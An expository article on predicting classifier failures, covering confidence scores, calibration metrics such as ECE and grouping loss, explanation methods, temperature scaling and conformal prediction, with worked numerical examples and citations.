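# Predicting when a model will fail: explanations, uncertainty estimates and true error rates

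## Failures, confidence scores and explanations

A model fails when its prediction does not match the correct answer. Failure prediction is the task of identifying which predictions are wrong before anyone has checked them. It matters wherever a machine-learning model is useful but not good enough to run alone. For example, a hospital that uses software to read scans would like to send the doubtful cases to a radiologist and accept the software's reading of the rest, so it needs a signal that identifies the doubtful cases.

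Several kinds of signal might predict when a model will fail. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. Other methods estimate uncertainty, which researchers divide into an aleatoric part (it remains however much training data there is) and an epistemic part (more data could reduce it). Explanation methods identify what in the input, or inside the model, led to a prediction. People use all of these signals to decide how far to trust an answer, but the signals measure different things, and treating them as equivalent causes a good deal of confusion.

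### How a classifier arrives at a confidence

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A neural network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into numbers that look like probabilities, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

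Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest value, and people read that value as its confidence.

There is some basis for reading softmax values as probabilities, since they are positive and add up to one, and training pushes up the value of the correct class on the training examples. But the formula doesn't ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67% of the time. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the problem to the exponential, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the output. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

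A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The largest softmax value is one example, but a confidence score need not be a probability or even lie between 0 and 1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a similarly broad definition.

### What "the probability of error" can mean

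Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.80. Fifty of those 100 are sharp, and the model has a 5% chance of error on each. The other fifty are blurred, and the model has a 35% chance of error on each.

The blurred scan has a 35% probability of error, given everything the model can see in the image. We can call this the true error probability. Among all scans with a confidence of 0.80, the error rate is 20%, which averages over sharp and blurred scans. Across all 1,000 scans, it might be 8%. All three numbers are legitimate, and people call each of them the error probability, but the patient with the blurred scan presumably wants the 35%.

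With enough checked answers, anyone can estimate the 20% and the 8% by counting. The 35% is much harder to estimate, because each scan arrives once and the prediction on it is either right or wrong. De Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021) point out in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* that even the true error of an individual prediction is usually unknown when somebody has to act on it.

Calibration concerns the 20%. It is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions at that confidence that are right. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the usual formal condition for perfect calibration:

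P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Calibration only constrains average accuracy across all inputs given the same confidence, so the model above can be perfectly calibrated at 0.80 and still misstate the risk for every scan in the group. Real networks are often poorly calibrated even in this average sense. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had become worse in newer networks even as their classification error fell.

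### Calibration and ranking come apart

Suppose two models each make ten predictions and get eight right. Model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of those predictions are right, but its identical scores can't help find the two errors. Model B gives 0.99 to its eight right answers and 0.95 to its two wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated, because its mean confidence is 0.982 against an accuracy of 0.80, and every prediction it makes at 0.95 is wrong. But flagging Model B's predictions with confidence below 0.97 would catch both errors without flagging any right answers.

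Failure AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, computed for failures) is the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counting one half. Eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs. Model B orders all 16 correctly, so its failure AUROC is 1. Model A gives both predictions in each pair the same score, so it gets 0.5, the value expected from random scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

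Model B is also easier to repair. Relabelling 0.99 as 1 and 0.95 as 0 makes it perfectly calibrated on these ten predictions and preserves their order. Relabelling can't help Model A, because its ten scores are equal and would remain equal. The repair requires far more than ten predictions with known answers.

Whether a confidence score must be calibrated or only has to rank cases well depends on how it is used. Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough whenever a system only has to set cases aside, because one can pick a cut-off on checked data, such as the score below which the lowest-scoring 20% of cases fall, without interpreting the score. Someone who reads "0.95" on a screen and uses it to decide whether to order another test needs a calibrated score.

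### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among the predictions kept (the risk) changes with the share kept (the coverage), when a model's most confident predictions are kept first. A hospital with a fixed number of radiologists can use it to see what error rate remains once they have taken the doubtful cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Its use has since become routine. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, builds one for cervical smears, using the largest class probability as the confidence score.

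For the ten predictions the curves look like this.

| Share kept | 10% to 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, Model A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate, Model B | 0% | 11% | 20% |

Model A's scores are all tied, so its row gives the error rate expected from keeping cases at random. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, handles ties the same way. The area under the curve is the average error rate over the ten possible coverages, which is 0.20 for Model A and 0.031 for Model B. Lower is better, and 0.031 is the lowest possible value for a model with two errors in ten cases. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) derives this ideal curve, which stays at zero until coverage equals accuracy and then rises because only errors are left to add.

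The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores therefore does not change the curve, though it may alter calibration.

However, the area reflects both a model's accuracy and how well its scores identify its errors. A third model that gets nine of the ten right and gives all ten the same score has an area of 0.10, half of Model A's, but is no better at finding its errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns of this problem in comparisons between a single network and an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, because the ensemble is usually more accurate to begin with. Jaeger and colleagues consider it an advantage that the area combines the two, because some confidence methods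 change how the classifier trains, and one that added easily spotted errors would raise its failure AUROC by making the classifier worse. That is a fair reason to prefer the area when choosing a system to deploy. It seems safer to look at failure AUROC alongside accuracy when deciding whether a signal identifies wrong predictions.

### When the inputs change

Each of these measurements comes from a particular set of inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tuned on and those it receives in use. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish shifts where the correct class is still one the model can predict from shifts where it is not. A blurred photograph, a scan from another hospital's machine and an unfamiliar breed of dog are examples of the first kind. A meerkat shown to a classifier whose only classes are apes and bears is an example of the second, and any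 class the model predicts for it is a failure. Models also fail on inputs that have not shifted.

Distribution shift damages calibration in particular. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found higher calibration error under shift for all the models it compared, even after correcting each model's general tendency to be over- or underconfident. Confidence cut-offs also become less reliable. Jaeger and colleagues chose a cut-off for one confidence method to keep the error rate among accepted images below 15%. The guarantee held on new images from the same source but began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily.

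### What an explanation computes

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each part of the input a number showing how much it influenced the output. The parts might be words, patches of an image or entries in a patient's record.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), treats the model as a black box. To explain how the model classified a product review, LIME deletes random subsets of the words and records the model's output on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily and allowing only a few words a non-zero weight. These weights are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that the method cannot explain some predictions. For example, the presence or absence of patches cannot explain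 why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Say a model's average output for flu is 0.30 and its output for one patient is 0.80. The expected output is 0.50 given only that patient's fever and 0.40 given only the cough. If the fever comes first, it adds 0.20 and the cough then adds 0.30. If the cough comes first, it adds 0.10 and the fever then adds 0.40. SHAP averages each symptom's contribution over the possible orders, which gives 0.30 for the fever and 0.20 for the cough. Adding these to the average output of 0.30 gives the patient's 0.80.

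Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the output has this adding-up property along with two others: a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets less. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this uniqueness holds only once somebody has chosen how to compute the model's output with features missing, and that the choice affects the result.

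*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works inside convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of numbers called feature maps. Each map responds to some pattern across the picture. The method starts from the score for one class before the softmax. It computes how much that score would change in response to a small change at each position of each map in the last convolutional layer, and averages over positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the maps using those weights and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heat map (14 by 14 cells in some of the paper's networks) to lay over the image.

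With other methods, researchers look for information in the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass along. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from those activations. To give a causal account of a mechanism, researchers change internal components and record how the output changes, so they can identify which components produce it.

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM do not take into account whether a prediction is correct. SHAP would give each feature the same share of the flu output whether or not the patient had flu. An attribution can therefore expose an error only if a reader knows that a highlighted feature is irrelevant or if there is a record of past failures with similar attributions.

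### Convincing, faithful and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. They invent a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will do better with this system than without it, because silly-looking explanations accompany the errors, even though the explanations describe nothing about how the model works. Helping users spot errors is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

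Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's heat maps with the effect of masking patches of the image and found a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.220 for the best earlier method. This supports the claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods, but the correlation is weak. More plausible explanations may also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in explanations written by language models, though the sample was small and another language model graded the plausibility.

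A faithful explanation can also reveal that a correct prediction rests on a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% of held-out posts right, partly thanks to words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Rejecting every prediction that relied on "Posting" would have discarded many correct answers. Distrusting the classifier was still justified, because it got only 57.3% right on web pages about the two subjects, where those accidental cues were of little use.

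The same paper gives the opposite case, in which an image network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one and LIME showed that the fretboard was responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues comment that such an explanation increases trust even though the answer is wrong, since the network is not behaving unreasonably. That is a sensible judgement of the network, but it would be a mistake to trust this prediction more because of the explanation.

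### The claim and its rival

Ribeiro and colleagues offered explanations of individual predictions as "a solution to the 'trusting a prediction' problem", meaning whether a user trusts a prediction enough to act on it. In their example, a model diagnoses flu, and the explanation shows a doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge the model lacks to accept or reject the diagnosis. They tested their explanation method, LIME, with both people and simulated users. In the simulation, a prediction was "untrustworthy" if it changed after the removal of features the experimenters had declared unreliable, so a wrong prediction could count as trustworthy. Five years later, de Bie and colleagues, who distinguish trustworthiness from correctness, observed that researchers had struggled to show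 that explanations help users judge the reliability of predictions.

The rival claim, from the same year, is much less ambitious. Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that the largest softmax probability separates right answers from wrong ones, even though it is a poor guide to the error rate if taken literally. Its AUROC for detecting failures was 0.97 on handwritten digits, although the wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%. It was 0.87 on a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, where the error rate was about 21%. Using this probability requires no extra computation and no person to interpret it.

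Both claims could be true, since an explanation might add information that the confidence score lacks. A fair test is whether people or programs find more errors with the score and the explanation than with the score alone. The guitar example is a reason for caution, because the explanation made a low-confidence prediction look better. The network's confidence was only 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar", so even a lenient cut-off would have set the prediction aside.

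## Measuring calibration against observed error rates

To measure calibration, researchers need many predictions with known answers and a way to group predictions with similar confidence, and most of the difficulties come from the grouping.

### The reliability diagram and ECE

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and plot the share of right answers in each bin. For a calibrated model, the points lie close to the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* points out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few predictions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on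 Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, adds two histograms of confidence beneath the curve, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Their overlap gives an idea of how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

ECE reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = (n₁/n) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

Here n is the number of predictions and M the number of bins. For bin m, n_m is the number of predictions in it, acc_m the share that are right and conf_m their mean confidence. Take 100 predictions in two bins:

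| Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, but the ECE uses absolute values, so these errors don't offset each other. The gap between the overall mean confidence of 0.78 and the overall accuracy of 0.71 is only 0.07.

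ECE usually covers only the predicted class. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The usual ECE would cover the 50% but not the 10%, which presumably matters more to the patient. Researchers can check each class's probability separately, but they need more data.

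### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a bin has a mean confidence of 0.7. Half of its predictions have an accuracy of 0.5 and the other half an accuracy of 0.9. The bin's accuracy is 0.7, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is zero. This zero gap can hide different things, depending on whether the model gave the two halves different scores.

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.69 and are right 50% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.71 and are right 90% of the time. The bin looks calibrated because its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, but splitting it would show a gap of 0.19 in each half. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can make the calibration error look smaller but never larger. They also show that for any choice of bins there are cases where the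 binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They recalibrated VGG16, an image network, on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins indicated that it was at least twice that.

If both halves have a confidence of exactly 0.7, the model is calibrated at 0.7 and no choice of bins will reveal a problem. The same is true of the sharp and blurred scans, which all had a confidence of 0.80. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study the resulting error, called grouping loss, in *Beyond calibration*. In its simplest form, grouping loss is the average squared difference between each prediction's true probability of being right and the average of those probabilities among predictions with the same confidence. Both halves in the example are 0.2 away from 0.7, so the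 grouping loss is 0.04.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss. They take the predictions at one confidence level and use a decision tree to divide them into regions based on activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They then measure accuracy in each region on images not used to build the tree. If accuracy differs between regions by more than chance would produce, there is grouping loss. They also subtract the part of the estimate that comes from binning different scores together. The estimate is only a lower bound because it misses any variation within a region.

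They applied this to 15 image networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, looked calibrated after its scores were corrected but was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning and no evidence of it on the five topics included. So the average error rate at a given confidence seems most likely to mislead about individual cases when the inputs have shifted. But the method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, so a result near zero can't rule it out on familiar inputs.

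### Choosing bins and correcting for noise

The number of bins is arbitrary, but it affects the result. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for examining model outputs, draws reliability diagrams for a classifier of breast cancer data, and going from 8 bins to 10 changes the diagram considerably. The placement of the bins also affects the result. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) distinguishes bins of equal width from adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. When a network gives most of its predictions a confidence above 0.9, ten bins of equal width put nearly everything in the top bin and leave the others almost empty. Adaptive bins avoid this and show the crowded region in more detail. But errors can still cancel inside an adaptive bin, especially where predictions are sparse and the bin has to be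 wide.

Sampling noise inflates estimates of expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions in a bin, all with a confidence of 0.80, its accuracy will often be 0.7 or 0.9 by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. The average gap in this example is about 0.10, though the true gap is zero. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, it falls to about 0.01. Using more bins reduces the cancellation of overconfidence and underconfidence within bins, but it leaves fewer predictions in each, which increases the error from sampling noise.

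Debiased estimators subtract the part of the gap that noise would produce on average. The one Kumar and colleagues recommend, which comes from meteorology, subtracts acc × (1 − acc) / (n_m − 1) from the squared gap in each bin. In the 100-prediction example, if every prediction has exactly its bin's mean confidence, the squared gaps are 0.0225 and 0.0025 and the corrections are 0.0032 and 0.0058. The second bin's correction is larger than its squared gap, so that gap is no larger than we would expect from noise. The weighted average falls from 0.0145 to 0.0103. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples this estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the number the uncorrected estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of bins. For the absolute gaps in ECE, they offer only a heuristic correction. Neither correction recovers errors that have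 cancelled inside a bin.

Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE measures calibration error without bins, so a small change in a score can't move a prediction across a bin edge. It takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each prediction and averages these differences over predictions with similar confidence, giving the nearest ones more weight. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method also sets the width of this neighbourhood automatically, by finding the width that equals the resulting error. Opposite errors at neighbouring confidences can still partly cancel. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) also criticises the smooth ECE diagram for not showing how informative the scores are, which can make two recalibration methods hard to tell apart on it.

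### Scoring rules that reward the true probability

The earlier Model A, which gave every prediction its overall accuracy as the confidence, has an ECE of zero even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A scoring rule avoids this problem by scoring each prediction separately. Let c be the confidence and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is (c − y)². Log loss is −log c if the answer is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong. For both rules, the model's score is the average over its predictions, and lower is better. With more than two classes, researchers often apply both rules to the full list of class probabilities.

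Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probability, and only that, gives the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the score is lowest when c = q. The plain distance |c − y| lacks this property. With q = 0.7, the expected distance is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so overstating confidence would improve the score. Log loss and the Brier score differ mostly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer at a confidence of 1 gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under log loss.

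The average Brier score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here a is the overall accuracy. The calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, so it is high when error rates differ widely between confidence levels. In the 100-prediction example, the Brier score is 0.218, which is 0.0145 − 0.0024 + 0.2059. The resolution is tiny because the model is right on 75% of its high-confidence answers and 65% of its low-confidence ones. This low resolution is arguably a worse defect than the overconfidence, and ECE does not measure it.

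The irreducible part of a(1 − a) is the average of q(1 − q), the score that would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every prediction. The rest measures how much the true probabilities vary. A model with full resolution would capture all of that variation, and grouping loss is the part that the actual model misses. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore write the expected loss as the sum of calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. For the bin at 0.7 with halves at 0.5 and 0.9, these are 0, 0.04 and 0.17.

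This split also shows that a proper score can identify which of two models has better probabilities on the same data, but not how far the better model's probabilities are from the true ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 might have perfect probabilities on a hard task or poor ones on an easy task. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about log loss.

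### Calibration within groups and calibration of entropy

Multicalibration is stricter than calibration because it requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a predefined set, where groups may overlap. If blurred scans were one of the groups, the model that gave sharp and blurred scans the same 0.80 would fail. Multicalibration detects grouping loss only between groups included in the set. For each combination of group and confidence bin, Dai and colleagues calculate the average difference between true and stated probability and weight it by the combination's share of all cases. Their measure is the largest of these weighted differences, so a small group has little effect on it, even when the group's error is severe. Noise inflates this measure as well. When they estimated it from observed outcomes in simulated tasks, even the true probabilities had a positive error.

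Some methods output an uncertainty instead of a confidence. This is often the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and zero when one class has all the probability. *CLUE* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) describes uncertainty calibration error (UCE) as the counterpart of ECE for these methods. UCE sorts predictions into bins by uncertainty and averages the gap between uncertainty and error rate. Using entropy here is questionable, because entropy is not an error probability. For example, a two-class model that always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero. But its entropy is 0.47 bits and its error rate is 0.10, so its UCE is 0.37. The two measures agree if uncertainty is defined as one minus the confidence, a definition *CLUE* also gives.

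### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest common way to correct a network's confidence after training. It divides all the logits by a single temperature T before the softmax. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labeled examples. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For example, with T = 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Scaling doesn't change accuracy because the predicted class stays the same.

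*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* introduced the method for this purpose in 2017. It reported that neural networks were less well calibrated than in research from 2005, which had found them well calibrated on two-class problems. These are some of its results, with 15 bins. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes, and 20 News and Reuters are collections of news texts.

| Network and data | ECE before | ECE after |
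|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers, ImageNet | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| Averaging network, 20 News | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Averaging network, Reuters | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible corrections did not do better. One that applies a full matrix to the logits raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%, because it has so many parameters that it overfits the held-out examples. The paper links overconfidence to deeper and wider networks and to weaker regularization (the constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), but does not claim to have established the cause. Its plausible explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, test error fell from 29% to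 27% while log loss on the test images got worse.

These numbers don't necessarily apply to newer networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the 2021 follow-up, found that the most recent image models of its time were among the best calibrated, notably those that did not use convolutions. The figures after correction are also probably too low, given what Kumar and colleagues found about 15 bins, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that recalibration does not change grouping loss. Even so, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls the method the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training.

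### Why rescaling does not help find errors

A strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence scores preserves their order and any ties, so it changes neither failure AUROC nor the risk-coverage curve.

In the 100-prediction example, replacing 0.90 with 0.75 and 0.60 with 0.65 reduces the ECE from 0.11 to zero. The 71 right and 29 wrong predictions form 2,059 right-wrong pairs. The right prediction has the higher score in 630 of them, and the scores are tied in 1,039. The replacement doesn't change these counts, so failure AUROC is 0.56 both before and after. The Brier score falls by 0.0145, which is exactly the calibration part.

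This argument applies only when calibration rescales the confidence score itself, which some methods do not do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* states that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions. This is true of the classes for a single input, and of confidence across inputs when there are two classes. With three or more classes, the ranking across inputs can change because the new top probability depends on all the logits. For example, an input with logits 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91, and one with logits 2, 0 and −10 has 0.88. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.69 and 0.73, so the order reverses. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, which creates new ties because every score on a step gets the same value.

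A calibration method can also change the order of examples when they are ranked by a score other than confidence in the predicted class. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, look for wrong labels in training data by finding examples where a model has little confidence in the given label. In a toy dataset where one class made up 10% of the examples, the ten labels with the lowest confidence all belonged to that class, because the model was underconfident about it. After calibration, the ten lowest came from both classes. Raising the probability of the rare class lowers the probability of the common one, so the scores of examples with different labels move in opposite directions. Calibration also improved detection on their benchmark of 19 datasets. Similarly, calibration could help find a model's own errors only by changing the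 order of the scores.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes an error rate α that the user will accept and produces a set of classes that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a separate calibration set of n labelled examples. It gives each calibration example a nonconformity score that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability, such as one minus that probability. The threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The prediction set for a new input contains every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

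With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An input with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox gets the set {cat, dog}.

The guarantee is that P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however accurate the model is, but a bad model makes the sets larger.

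Conformal prediction's 90% coverage guarantee is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a population where the model has memorized 90% of the cases and fails on the rest. Prediction sets that always contain the true class for the memorized cases and never for the others satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to prediction sets of a given size. If 80% of inputs get a single class that is right 87.5% of the time, and the other 20% get a set containing every class, overall coverage is 90% but the single-class predictions are wrong 12.5% of the time. A guarantee for every possible input would solve this, but in general no method can provide one from finite data unless it makes strong assumptions or returns uselessly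 large sets.

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration data and new data to be exchangeable, so it no longer holds under distribution shift. If a hospital sets its threshold with scans from an old machine and then buys a new one, coverage can fall below 90% with no warning. The hospital can restore average coverage without changing the model by labelling some new scans and using them to reset the threshold. But the new threshold will be too strict for some scans and too lenient for others.

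Zhou and colleagues try to improve coverage on the inputs where the old model is unreliable. They split a labelled sample from the new population in two and use one half to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model's answer is right and so, in effect, estimates the true error probability. Its inputs are the old model's input and signals such as the old model's largest softmax value. They use the other half to set thresholds. One version, for two classes, replaces the old model's probability for the predicted class with the audit model's estimate. Another version keeps the old model's scores but divides inputs by the audit model's rating at several levels, and requires 90% coverage both above and below each level.

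Zhou and colleagues tested the method on images of tissue that may contain tumours. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. All the methods reached 90% coverage on average. Standard conformal prediction fell well short of 90% on images where the old model was unreliable, and adding temperature scaling did not fix this. The audited versions came closer on those images, with prediction sets of about the same size. The true reliability of each image was unknown, so Zhou and colleagues estimated it from the old model's accuracy on the 50 most similar images in a separate set. The pattern was the same on simulated data, where they knew the true reliability. The "unknown shift" in the title means that the method assumes nothing about how the inputs changed. It still needs labelled examples from the new population (between 200 and 2,000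 in the tumour test). With very few of them, the audit model may be poor, which Zhou and colleagues consider the method's main limitation.

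## Simulated tasks in which the true error probability is known

Ordinary data can show whether a model is calibrated, but not whether its probability for a single input is right, because each input has only one recorded outcome. A firm that defaults may have had a 90% chance of defaulting or a 5% chance.

Researchers can estimate the true error probability by collecting many labels for the same input, or they can simulate a task and set its probabilities themselves.

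### A case small enough to calculate

Suppose a lender sees a group of firms that look identical on paper. Thirty per cent of them have a weak cash buffer, which the lender can't see, and all of these default. The other 70% default with probability 0.1. Given what the lender can see, the probability of default for any one of these firms is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

The best guess is "no default", which is wrong 37% of the time. This is the Bayes error for these firms, the lowest error rate any predictor can reach from the information available. A lender who could see the cash buffer would be wrong only 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1). When inputs differ, the Bayes error of a two-class task is the probability of the less likely class, averaged over all inputs.

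An unavoidable error can still be foreseeable. Nobody can tell which of these firms will default, but a model that gives them a default probability of 0.37 and safer firms 0.02 would identify the right group for human review.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a stated probability q is from the true probability p:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. If a model gives these firms a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 ln(0.37/0.5) + 0.63 ln(0.63/0.5), or about 0.034 nats. At a stated probability of 0.1 it is about 0.26. It is zero only when q = p. KL divergence is also the part of the expected log loss that a better model could remove. The expected log loss is 0.693 when the model states 0.5 and 0.659 when it states the true 0.37. With real data, we could estimate the 0.693 but could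 not divide it into 0.659 and 0.034.

### Repeated human labels

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They collected about 51 judgements per image and used the share of people choosing each class as an estimate of its probability. They called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H.

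*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a text dataset with 100 human judgements on each of 4,645 examples. In about two thirds of the examples, people read a short description and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One description is of a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labellers had called this correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". A benchmark that used the original majority label would therefore mark a model wrong for answering "neither", the most defensible answer.

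The majority label changed in 25% of the examples from one source and 32% of those from another. Nie and colleagues had chosen examples from these sources on which only three of five labellers agreed, so the changes amount to only 4% and 5% of the full sets. The models they tested were almost always right on examples where people agreed and barely better than guessing where people disagreed most.

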